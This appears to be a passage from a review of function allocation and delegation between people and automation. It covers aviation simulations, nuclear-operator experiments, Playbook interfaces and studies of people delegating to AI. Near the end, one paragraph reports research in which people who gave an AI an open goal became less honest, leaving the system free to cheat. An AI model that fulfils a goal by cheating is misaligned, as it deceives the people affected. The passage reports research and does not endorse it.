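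1. *Each agent can do each function it receives.* A comparison in the style of Fitts's list checks this and nothing else.
2. *Each agent can do its whole set of functions.* Suppose a controller reroutes an airliner during its descent. The crew must answer the controller, find the new chart and reprogram the flight management system. Each job is easy, but all three arrive together.
3. *The team can manage the teamwork that the division creates.* Lowering the flaps is *taskwork*, because it acts on the aircraft. Entering a new altitude for the autopilot, or checking that it has levelled off, is *teamwork*. Every division of the same taskwork brings its own teamwork.
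4. *The division suits the way the work unfolds.* A pilot may fly by hand while the autothrottle controls the engines. Pitch and speed affect each other, so when the autothrottle changes the speed, the pilot has to correct the pitch.
5. *Designers choose the division deliberately, and early.* Once the software and displays exist, changing them is so expensive that companies often try to fix a bad allocation with procedures and training.

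Feigh and Pritchett set out what any allocation should achieve but give no procedure for finding one that does, and they do not expect a single allocation to suit every kind of operation. A designer can check individual abilities on paper, but whether jobs will pile up or interfere with each other depends on timing. Feigh and Pritchett therefore argue that many such timing problems appear only in a simulation or in real operations.

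### The double bind

In 1985 David Woods gave the name *responsibility-authority double bind* to a problem that arises when a machine has authority over a function but a person remains responsible for the outcome.

Suppose the flight management system starts a descent that seems too early to the captain. If she can see the system's calculations, she can judge whether the descent is right. Otherwise, she must either let it continue or override it, without knowing which is safer, and she is accountable for the result either way. People in this position often trust automation too much or too little. Investigators then tend to attribute a bad outcome to human error, even though the allocation gave the captain no good basis for her decision.

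Feigh and Pritchett add that designers hold machines to a lower standard than people. Somebody who gives a function to a colleague considers whether the colleague can take responsibility for it, but designers usually consider only whether a machine can carry out the function in the conditions they expect.

The double bind also creates work, because the responsible person has to monitor whatever has the authority. A system's level of automation doesn't reflect this work. An alert that only recommends a manoeuvre ranks low on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but a pilot with no time to evaluate it may obey. A system much higher on the scale may have little influence if the pilot keeps overriding it. To find the monitoring, a designer has to list the functions for which one agent has authority and another has responsibility, then count the checks each function requires.

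### Simulating an arrival at Los Angeles

A team at Georgia Tech that included Feigh and Pritchett did this for an airliner in a project that NASA funded from 2006 to 2010. The project's final report is by Eric Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies Between Humans and Flight Deck Automation*. (Matthew Johnson, who developed coactive design, is a different researcher.) The team simulated a Boeing 747-400 flying a published arrival route into Los Angeles, from 31,000 feet down to 150 feet, under four function allocations:

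- *Highly automated.* Controllers' instructions go straight into the flight management system, which works out the path and directs the autopilot. The pilot lowers the flaps and landing gear, runs the checklists and monitors. No airliner worked this way yet.
- *Mostly automated.* The pilot receives the instructions by radio and programs them into the flight management system, which does the rest.
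- *Mixed.* The flight management system handles the route over the ground. The pilot handles the descent by setting targets for altitude and speed on a panel.
- *Mostly manual.* The pilot sets the heading too, though the autopilot still moves the controls to meet the targets.

The simulated pilot worked in one of three *cognitive control modes*. An opportunistic pilot reacts only to immediate needs. A tactical pilot follows a routine scan of the instruments, and a strategic pilot also looks for future problems. In a tailwind, for example, the strategic pilot checked the descent every 15 seconds, and every 2 seconds once the aircraft was more than 50 feet off its path. The tactical pilot checked once a minute, and the opportunistic pilot didn't adjust the descent path.

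The four scenarios were a normal arrival, a late clearance to descend, an unexpected reroute and an unexpected tailwind. The last three had three versions each. The team also limited the pilot to 3, 7 or 50 actions at once (50 was effectively no limit). All the combinations made 360 simulated flights.

Each action in the model has a performer, a duration and a next due time. The program schedules the pilot's next check on progress by dividing the distance to the next point on the route by the aircraft's maximum speed. If that speed is 360 knots, the pilot checks again after 100 seconds when ten nautical miles away, but after only 10 seconds when one nautical mile away. When more actions fall due than the pilot can handle, the program delays or interrupts those with the lowest priority.

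### Eight measures

The team wanted measures specific enough to compare two similar allocations. Advice that automation should be a "good team member" is too vague for that.

| Measure | What the team recorded |
|---|---|
| Workload | How many actions the pilot has to perform, how long they take in total, and how long they exceed the pilot's limit |
| Coherency | The share of functions that belong wholly to the pilot or wholly to the automation |
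| Mismatch of responsibility and authority | Functions that the automation performs and the pilot answers for, and the monitoring they create |
| Interruption | How often the automation breaks into a briefing or checklist |
| Boundary conditions | How long the automation is in a situation where it can't meet its targets |
| Adaptation to context | A judgement of how well the allocation suits each cognitive control mode |
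| Stability of the work | The share of the pilot's actions whose occurrence or timing the pilot could not predict |
| Mission performance | Engine thrust, time to land, and the number of air traffic restrictions broken |

Coherency is the easiest to work through. The team described the arrival with an abstraction hierarchy, as the helicopter researchers did for a scouting mission. The hierarchy has 21 items: 2 goals at the top, then 3 priorities, 6 general functions and 10 detailed functions. Under the highly automated allocation, all 10 detailed functions and 4 of the 6 general functions each belong to either the pilot or the automation alone. The pilot and the automation share the other two general functions: managing the aircraft's energy, because the pilot has to monitor the descent, and managing communication, because the pilot still confirms the instructions that arrive by data link.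 They also share every priority and goal. Coherency is therefore (10 + 4) ÷ 21, or 67%.

Giving the radio back to the pilot puts all communication on the pilot's side and raises coherency to 15 ÷ 21, or 71%. Johnson acknowledges that the result depends on how the modeller drew the hierarchy and recommends using the percentages only to compare allocations within one model. Even then, moving a single function changes coherency by almost five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

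The mismatch count depends on a more doubtful assumption. The team treated a certified autopilot as responsible for heading, speed and vertical speed, so they did not count those functions as mismatched. By law and custom, the captain would still have to answer for an autopilot that let the speed fall too low. Counting them as mismatched would add three to every allocation's total. The ranking of the allocations would not change, but even the mostly manual cockpit would have a double bind.

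### What happened in the simulated flights

| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions per flight, with no practical limit | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 |
| Coherency | 67% | 71% | 67% | 76% |
| Mismatched functions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Interruptions per flight | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Seconds per flight in which the aircraft needed to descend faster than its limit | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 |

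The mixed allocation required the most actions on average, because the pilot had to set targets on the panel, as in the manual cockpit, and also monitor the automation's handling of the route. The number of actions varied widely between conditions, though, and only the differences between the mixed allocation and the two automated ones were statistically significant.

High automation changed the kind of work the pilot did more than the amount. In the two automated allocations, most of the pilot's actions were monitoring, and more of that monitoring came from mismatches between responsibility and authority. The pilot took fewer actions, but they tended to last longer, and their total duration did not differ significantly between the highly automated cockpit and the mostly manual one.

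When the simulated pilot could handle only three actions at once, it dropped monitoring first, and it dropped the most in the automated cockpits, which relied on monitoring most. An opportunistic pilot dropped all the monitoring that resulted from mismatches. Real flights might show no problems for years under these conditions, since unmonitored automation usually works.

Interruptions to a checklist or briefing, by contrast, were less frequent with automation. They occurred about once in five flights in the automated cockpits and about once per flight in the more manual ones. The main cause was an alert that sounds when the aircraft is ten knots too fast, which happened less often with automation because the flight management system held the speed more closely than the pilot did. One alert, a reminder to reset the target altitude, occurred only with high automation and only when the clearance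 to descend came late.

No allocation performed best in every scenario. When the clearance came late, the aircraft had to descend steeply. The flight management system had a preset limit on its rate of descent, and the team assumed that the pilot would not notice this limit. The two automated cockpits were more than 400 feet off the planned path for 621 and 650 seconds, compared with about 435 seconds for each of the other two. In the tailwind scenario, the automated cockpits did better because the software adjusted its targets continuously, while the pilot did so only at intervals. The allocation hardly affected fuel use or landing time.

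One result looks like an artefact of the simulated controller, which issued clearances at fixed times. In the mostly manual cockpit, the strategic pilot broke more restrictions in the tailwind than less careful pilots did. Johnson suggests that the wind carried the aircraft ahead of schedule, so it levelled off before the next clearance arrived and was too close to the next point to descend in time. A real controller, seeing the aircraft early on radar, might well have cleared it sooner.

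### How far the team validated the measures

Johnson counts the measures as valid if they detect the problems described in earlier research, and most of them did. The monitoring burden appeared where those studies had described it, and the pilot's work became less predictable as automation increased, which agreed with a 2007 study by Miller and Parasuraman.

The model's agreement with earlier research is a weak test, because the team built the model from much the same literature. The programmers gave the pilot extra monitoring actions in the automated cockpits, then counted more monitoring there, so the agreement can't confirm the earlier research. The count is still useful, since nobody could have known in advance that the mixed cockpit would need 902 actions. The workload limits were also hypothetical, and the team relied on judgement alone to assess adaptation to context.

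The aircraft model is better supported than the pilot model. The team modelled the aircraft's motion in full, updating it every twentieth of a second, and took the autopilot's behaviour from a model that had been used and validated in earlier studies with human participants. The final report lists further validation of the measures as future work.

### Searching for the best allocation

Once a designer can score an allocation, a computer can search for the one with the best score. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten functions between two agents, even when no function is shared.

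Byeon, Choi and Hwang (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation in a Human-Autonomy Teaming*, scenario, search for an *adaptive* allocation, one that changes with the situation. Their method has three steps:

1. Analyse the teamwork and list all the allocations that are possible for the team.
2. Simulate the team over time under these allocations, by trial and error, in varied conditions.
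3. Choose the allocation to use in each situation, given the physical conditions, the information available and the person's mental workload.

The method optimises a combination of task performance, mental workload and a form of coherency similar to the one Johnson's team measured. Byeon and colleagues illustrated it with a simulated disaster-relief operation in which a modelled person and a fleet of drones deliver supplies.

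An allocation is optimal only for the chosen combination of measures. Suppose one allocation scores 90 for performance and 80 for workload, and another scores 80 and 40. If the designer subtracts a tenth of the workload from the performance, the first wins by 82 to 76. If the designer subtracts half, the second wins by 60 to 50. A computer can't determine the right weight, so people have to choose it, and that choice raises the same disagreements that the Army's trade-space workshop was meant to bring into the open.

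Feigh and Pritchett warn that each change in an adaptive allocation makes the person's work less predictable. An optimiser that omits this effect may switch functions back and forth for small gains, while the person struggles to keep track of who is doing what.

### A manager that learns whom to put in charge

*Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024) presents a method in which software called the manager chooses which team member has control. The designer doesn't have to supply a model of how each member makes decisions. The manager is trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different choices, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to favour the choices that earn more.

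In their example, either a human driver or an autonomous driving system controls a car. Whichever has control keeps it until the car breaks a constraint, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from other vehicles. The manager then observes the situation and chooses again, and it may choose the same driver. Its reward favours good team performance and few interventions. A designer can set a larger penalty for near-collisions than for speeding, so that the manager puts more weight on avoiding them.

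Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager in simulated traffic, with one agent representing the human driver and another the autonomous system. When one driver was much better, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When the two were closer in ability and conditions varied, the team achieved up to about 187% of the better driver's solo performance. This gain is plausible where the drivers have different weaknesses, because the manager can give each the situations that suit it.

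The arrangement fits software agents better than people. The manager reconsiders who should drive only after the car has broken a constraint, so a person might receive control when the car is already too close to the one in front. Bainbridge's argument applies here, since that person may have been doing nothing for half an hour. Only one driver has control at a time, which leaves out the mutual support that coactive design tries to build. The human driver also never decides to delegate. If the manager gives control to the autonomous system and the car crashes, a court may still hold the person responsible, even though they had no authority over the driving or the choice of driver.

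### When the better teammate is the less accurate machine

In most of these models the designer takes the machine's abilities as given and divides the work around them. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, instead assume that people's choices determine the division, and work out what machine to build. They find that the best machine to delegate to may be less accurate on its own than another the designer could have built.

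The result depends on what each party can observe. The person sees some features of a case and the machine sees others. Cases that look the same to the person form a *category*, and she has to make the same decision for all of them. In each category, she compares her own average error with the machine's and delegates if the machine's is smaller. The machine then acts, and nobody reviews its choice.

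Suppose a traveller uses an AI agent to decide how many days before a trip to buy a ticket. She knows whether the trip is personal or for business, and the agent knows whether fares are rising or falling. The four combinations are equally common, and these are the right answers:

| | Fares rising | Fares falling |
|---|---|---|
| Personal trip | 50 days | 10 days |
| Business trip | 10 days | 10 days |

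The *loss* from a decision is the square of the error in days. The traveller gets every business trip right. For personal trips, she can't tell which column she is in, so her best choice is the average, 30 days. This is always off by 20 days, so the loss is 400.

A designer who wants the most accurate machine averages each column. The machine then buys 30 days ahead when fares are rising and 10 days ahead when they are falling. It is off by 20 days half the time, so its average loss is 200 for either kind of trip. The traveller therefore delegates her personal trips and books the business ones herself, which makes her average loss over all trips 100.

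Now suppose the designer ignores business trips and builds a machine that buys 50 days before departure when fares are rising and 10 days before when they are falling. Its timing is perfect for personal trips, but for business trips it is off by 40 days half the time.

| Machine | Loss if it decides every trip | Loss on personal trips | Loss on business trips | Loss of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
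| Most accurate alone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Built for personal trips | 400 | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The second machine's error is twice as high when it works alone, but the team makes no mistakes. The most accurate machine was less accurate on personal trips in exchange for being more accurate on business trips, which nobody was going to delegate to it.

The traveller would need neither machine if she could see which way fares were moving. Because she can't, she has to delegate either none of her personal trips or all of them, including those where the first machine is off by 20 days.

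Greenwood and colleagues give a larger example, with four categories on each side. Working alone, the most accurate machine has a loss of 202 and the best delegate has a loss of 268. But the team's loss is 54.5 with the most accurate machine and only 5.3 with the best delegate. They prove that the gap between the two teams can be arbitrarily large.

To find the best delegate, a designer has to choose which categories the machine should handle and optimise the machine for those alone. With 20 categories, there are more than a million possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that the general problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also find fast methods for some cases, such as those where the person or the machine observes only a few features.

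A designer could also release a machine, observe where people use it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. In the ticket example, this produces the perfect team in one round, because the traveller already gives the first machine her personal trips. Greenwood and colleagues found in simulations that the process often does well but can settle on a machine that isn't the best.

A small change to the example shows how it could fail. Suppose business trips must be booked 90 days ahead. The most accurate machine now buys at 70 days when fares are rising and at 50 when they are falling, so its loss on personal trips is 1,000. The traveller's own loss on those trips is still 400, so she never uses the machine, even though one built for personal trips would still have been perfect. The designer therefore has no uses to learn from.

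The specialised machine is riskier if people delegate badly. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people know how well the machine does in each category, perhaps from experience, and choose accordingly. In the original example, suppose the traveller mistakenly delegates a share *q* of her business trips. The team's loss is then 400*q* with the specialised machine and 100 + 100*q* with the most accurate one, so the specialised machine is better only while *q* is less than one third. A designer who can't prevent such mistakes might prefer the most accurate machine, which does tolerably in every category, or might make the specialised machine refuse business trips if it can recognise them. Greenwood and colleagues show how to add biases to their model, such as a reluctance to use algorithms, but the size of any bias has to be measured by observing people.

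### Peaks in the work and assumptions about people

Simulation is especially good at finding short periods of overload that don't show up in an average. In the mixed cockpit, the pilot with a limit of three actions at a time ran out of capacity because the actions bunched together. The average was fewer than one and a half at a time, since the pilot's actions added up to about 2,400 seconds and a normal arrival takes about 1,660.

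The timing and length of the actions produce the overload, but the programmers decided how the simulated pilot responds to it by ranking most monitoring below other work. A real pilot might instead put off a checklist, work faster for a minute, or ask the controller for more time. The automated cockpits are safer than the simulation suggests if real pilots generally protect their monitoring, and more dangerous if automation that has never failed leads them to stop monitoring long before they are busy. Running 36,000 simulated flights instead of 360 would not show which is true, because every simulated pilot would follow the same rule.

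## Controlled experiments on automation, delegation and human performance

Experimenters can put real people in the position of those simulated pilots, make the automation fail, and measure what they do.

### Routine work and recovery from failure

Many human-factors researchers expect a higher degree of automation to help people perform while it works but to do more harm when it fails, because the person has lost track of the task. They call this the *lumberjack effect*, since a taller tree falls harder.

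In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey looked for the lumberjack effect in 18 experiments. To be included, an experiment had to vary the degree of automation ("DOA") and measure performance on the automated task, according to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues. It also had to measure either how people coped when the automation unexpectedly failed or their *situation awareness*, meaning their knowledge of what the system was doing. A higher degree of automation could mean automating one stage of the work more fully, automating a later stage, or automating more stages.

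Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and again by result. They then measured the correlation between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 when the rankings are opposite to +1 when they agree.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
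| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, though the experiments disagreed widely |

The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, and Onnasch and Manzey had worked on both, so the recovery figure is much less secure than it appears. From these results, the team advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery matters. The advice is plausible, since people who have been making the choices will know more about the state of the system.

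*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified a target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots made the largest tracking errors when they did everything by hand. They responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which suggests that having a decision to make kept them more alert. Response time is only an indirect sign of how well they would have recovered from a failure.

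How much to automate also depends on how often the automation fails, so even a firmly established trade-off would not be enough to decide it. Suppose that a more automated procedure saves a crew one minute each time it works and delays it by an extra hour when it fails. The gain and loss balance at one failure in 61 runs. At one failure in 1,000 runs, the crew saves a net 939 minutes, and the automation is worth having unless the lost hour could lead to something much worse than delay.

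### The dispute over nuclear operators

Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning, critics of levels of automation, doubted that the results applied to professionals running a complicated plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older nuclear simulator studies.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when a system failed. Analysts searched the measurements, videos and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They judged that this had probably happened in 17 of 144 cases, but when they examined each of the 17, they did not find the loss of performance they expected. The study varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty but not the degree of automation, so it can't show whether the operators would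 have done better with less automation.

Two experiments from 2002 varied the degree of automation in a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a written procedure and, at higher settings, carries out some of the steps. In the first, on a French simulator, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), but the degree of automation had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and could ignore the procedure system.

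Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported the other experiment in full. Eight licensed crews worked through realistic scenarios by hand and with three degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve in the plant's pressure relief system stuck open. Situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction, while workload and handling of the fault did not change detectably. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

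Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working, so crews never had to take over from failed automation. A system that helps people manage faults, and does not itself fail, might well improve their handling of a stuck valve. The scenario was still relevant to real work, because an operator relying on an automated procedure needs to notice when the plant stops responding, but it didn't test the central prediction.

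They also objected to the measure of awareness, which was based on operators' judgments of how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing that the valve is open. When the crews rated their own experience, they reported more trouble staying in touch with the procedure at higher degrees of automation (F(3,63) = 5.12), as the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance did not change. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine work and recovery.

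Eight crews is a very small sample for concluding that there was no effect. If two conditions truly differed by 0.8 standard deviations, usually considered a large effect, a paired comparison of eight crews would miss the difference about half the time. A crew that has already dealt with one stuck valve may also be watching for another.

Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis also identified four of the original 18 experiments as closer to real work. Only one of the four found the expected benefit to routine performance, and the three that measured awareness found no effect on it. But one had six participants and another had three in each condition, so these experiments have the same problem of small samples as the one with eight crews.

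The nuclear experiments therefore show how little evidence had supported the lumberjack effect among experts, though they don't refute it. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from one can't predict performance in the other. That argument also limits their own findings, because if complex systems are essentially unpredictable, a result from one procedure system in one control room is a poor guide to other plants.

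Better displays may reduce the trade-off by helping people see what they need to respond to. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing operators what automation was doing helped when it controlled individual components. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedures. AI agents also carry out sequences of steps, so this result suggests that making them observable requires more than displaying every action.

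### Adaptive and adaptable automation

The experimenters set the division of work in these studies. In *adaptive automation*, the machine changes the division while people are working, as the software manager did when it chose between a human driver and an autonomous system. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), writing for the US nuclear regulator, give poor task performance as an example of a possible trigger for such a change. In *adaptable automation*, the person decides when to change the division, as the search coordinator did when replacing a closed order with an open one.

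An adaptive system can relieve a person who is too busy to ask for help. But it also changes that person's job without a request, and a wrong change at a busy moment adds to the confusion. An adaptable system is easier to predict because the person makes the changes, but each change takes some attention, and may take the most when the person is busiest.

Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and their colleagues developed an adaptable system called Playbook. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002) applied it to groups of unmanned vehicles in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*. The name comes from team sports, where a captain can call one word and every player knows what to do. A *play* is a task template that specifies the subtasks and permitted variations. According to *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, the supervisor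 and the machines need a shared model of the tasks, arranged in levels, so that the supervisor can give an order at any level of detail.

An operator calls a play in roughly four steps:

1. The operator picks a play, such as "search an area".
2. The operator fills in as much detail as seems useful, and leaves the rest blank.
3. Planning software fills in the blanks and checks that the vehicles can carry out the result.
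4. The vehicles carry it out. The operator watches, and can adjust the play, call another one or steer a vehicle by hand.

The operator can fill in the details in five ways. For the missing walker on the north slope, they might look like this:

| Kind of instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Get usable pictures of the whole slope before dark |
| A full or partial plan | Start with the gully, then fly parallel lines |
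| A prohibition | Do not fly above 60 metres |
| A requirement | Use the drone with the heat-sensing camera |
| A priority | Finding the walker matters more than saving the battery |

A play lets the coordinator choose any level of delegation between Castelfranchi and Falcone's open and closed types. She can keep close control without writing a plan from scratch, and the software can reject an impossible order before a drone takes off.

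Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple delegation interface in three experiments with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. People controlled the robots by calling plays, by setting waypoints for each robot by hand, or with both methods available. The flexible interface improved the combined performance of the person and the robots.

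It makes sense that having both methods would help in this game, because plays let one person move several robots at once, and waypoints let that person respond when an opponent does something that no play covers. But the experiments compared a flexible interface with more restricted ones, and did not compare adaptable automation with adaptive automation. To do that, experimenters would give both groups the same possible divisions of work and vary only whether the person or the software switched between them.

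Playbook may also recreate Bainbridge's problem on a small scale. An operator who nearly always calls plays gets little practice with waypoints, but needs them mostly when the plays don't fit the situation.

### People who delegate to AI

To delegate well, an operator must judge correctly which work to hand over. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested this judgment with online workers who classified photographs. Each of the 100 images had ten possible labels, such as dog breeds, and workers earned five cents per correct answer. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier from Google that gives each label a score, which serves as the estimated probability that the label is correct.

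The first study had 449 workers in three groups. One group classified every image. Workers in the second group knew how accurate the AI was and could click a button to delegate an image to it, in which case the AI's answer counted as their own. The researchers used the third group to work out what would happen if the AI delegated images to people.

| Arrangement | Workers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
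| People alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| People could delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| AI could delegate to people | 146 | 87.0% |

The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by a little over two percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They would have been more accurate if they had delegated every image.

One explanation is that people dislike handing decisions to an algorithm, and another is that they don't know a good rule for when to do it. Fügener and colleagues tested both with 453 new workers, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group received no advice. A second group was told to delegate unless they were certain. For a third group, software applied this rule by delegating every image that a worker rated below 4.

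The workers who heard the rule mostly followed it. They delegated 34% of the images, compared with 13% in the group without advice, so reluctance to delegate was not the main obstacle. But their accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, which could have been due to chance. Enforcing the rule brought accuracy to 77.5%, about the same as the AI alone. This improvement was small (0.28 standard deviations) but statistically significant.

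Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack *metaknowledge*, the ability to tell what they know. Workers' certainty matched difficulty fairly well on easy images. But on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people got right, both their certainty and their choice to delegate were almost unrelated to difficulty.

The conclusion that people do not know what they know is a little too strong, although they were poor at ranking hard cases. When workers in the group without advice kept an image, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest, so they knew a good deal about their own ability. The analysis also measured difficulty by how many other people got an image right. A worker who owns an unusual breed of dog may be correct to feel certain about a picture that nearly everyone else gets wrong, but would look overconfident in this analysis.

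In a later study, feedback made little difference. The 141 workers who saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each image delegated about as often, and were about as accurate, as workers who saw neither.

To delegate well, people need to judge the AI's ability as well as their own. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) tested this in grammar, travel and questions about images. People were more likely to delegate when they believed more strongly that the AI would be right. But when they saw new evidence of its accuracy, they changed their beliefs only about half as much as probability theory requires. Evidence that should have raised an estimate from 60% to 80%, for example, would have raised it to only about 70%. People who update this slowly will keep avoiding a system after it has improved and keep relying on one after it has got worse.

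### AI that delegates to people

When the AI delegated in Fügener and colleagues' first study, it passed an image to a person whenever its own best score was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. Together they classified 87% of images correctly, close to the 89.9% they would have reached if every image had gone to whichever partner could classify it. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone, so even people who were fairly poor at classifying images were useful partners.

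The rule worked because the AI's scores were informative. They averaged 0.769 over the 100 images, close to its accuracy of 77%. People and the AI also made different mistakes, so people could often recognise the images that the AI got wrong.

Fügener and colleagues then blurred the images to test whether the advantage would hold when they were harder than those the AI had trained on. The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people alone scored 48%. When the AI delegated to people using the best threshold, the team still reached about 63%. The researchers found that threshold by trying many values on the results, so a designer who had to choose it beforehand might gain somewhat less. Nearly every threshold, however, beat both the AI alone and people alone.

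The workers classified all 100 images as usual, and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards, so no worker actually received an image from the AI. This isolated the effect of the delegation rule well, but it doesn't show how people respond to such a job. Someone who gets only the images that are hard for the AI might enjoy the challenge, as the researchers suggest, or might tire of it and start to guess. The person also loses authority, since the AI decides when they have a say.

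A language model that delegates may have to choose between a person and another program. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) adapted an earlier experiment on human participants. Researchers prompted each model 200 times, showing it how a human expert and an algorithm had performed on tasks such as predicting heart disease and having it bet on one of them. The models' biases were inconsistent, so a designer can't assume that a language model will delegate as sensibly as a classifier with a fixed threshold.

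### Teams compared with their best member

In most experiments on people and AI, the AI gives advice and the person makes the final decision, so neither delegates to the other. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 such experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the exercise for generative AI, using a system that adds new papers as they appear. The results are in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), and a positive number means that the team did better.

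| | 2024, mostly older kinds of AI | October 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both periods, people did better with AI than without it, but the team did worse than the better of the two did alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a typical case from the 2024 data, in which people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the team 69%.

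Whether teaming a person with an AI improves performance depends largely on which of them is stronger alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, the team outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This pattern fits the findings on metaknowledge. A person who is better at a task can probably also tell when to take the AI's advice, while a weaker person will sometimes overrule correct advice.

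The 2026 comparison of human-AI teams with their better member uses only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the teams' shortfall shrank from 0.35 to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the teams, because whichever member scored higher may have done so partly by luck, and a manager who has to choose between the person and the AI in advance won't always pick the better one.

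AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 review, from the search to the extraction of the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 more papers. It is also reassuring that the result agrees with the 2024 one, which came from almost entirely different papers. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits for people, which remains a concern because this can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished.

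The most useful finding for function allocation is that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different subtasks (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better member). Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But the finding agrees with Fügener and colleagues' result, in which each image had one decision-maker, so neither the person nor the AI could overturn the other's correct answer.

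This result supports the comparison strategy that Fitts's list inspired, but the AI in Fügener and colleagues' study compared abilities for each image, whereas a cockpit designer compares them once for a whole function. The difference matters because a person who is worse on average can still be the better choice in a quarter of cases.

### Different levels of help

A contractor can take on the right task and still do more or less than the client wanted. Filippo Cantucci and Falcone tested how people respond to the levels of help in the theory of delegation, which range from literal help to replacing the client's request with something better. In a pilot study, 26 people interacted with a small humanoid robot that acted as a museum assistant and recommended an exhibition. The robot could adjust how far it departed from the request based on what it inferred about the visitor.

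A museum is a low-stakes test of such help. A visitor who asks for Roman sculpture and gets Greek vases loses perhaps half an hour and can walk out, whereas the search coordinator whose drone abandons its route may fail to find the missing walker. People might welcome initiative from the robot but refuse it from the drone, so the experiment needs repeating with tasks in which an unexpected action could do serious harm.

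*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent built on a language model for everyday tasks, from booking flights to making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected both how well the user and agent performed together and how closely people's trust matched what the agent could do. It therefore seems that people should make separate decisions about delegating planning and delegating execution, as Falcone and Castelfranchi proposed.

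An open order can also change the client's behaviour. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* reports on research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which adapted a long-established test of honesty. People became much less honest when they delegated the task by giving an AI a goal and letting it choose the method. A client can ask for high profits without telling the system to cheat. The theory of delegation barely covers clients who leave an order open to avoid knowing how the contractor will fulfil it.

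### Short sessions, novices and planted failures

The workers in Fügener and colleagues' experiment spent about an hour on the task, which is normal for this kind of research. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with autonomous agents and found that few dealt with how a team improves over the long term. An hour is too short for a team to learn an agent's peculiarities and how to work around them, so experiments may miss some of the benefits of automation as well as the slow loss of skill.

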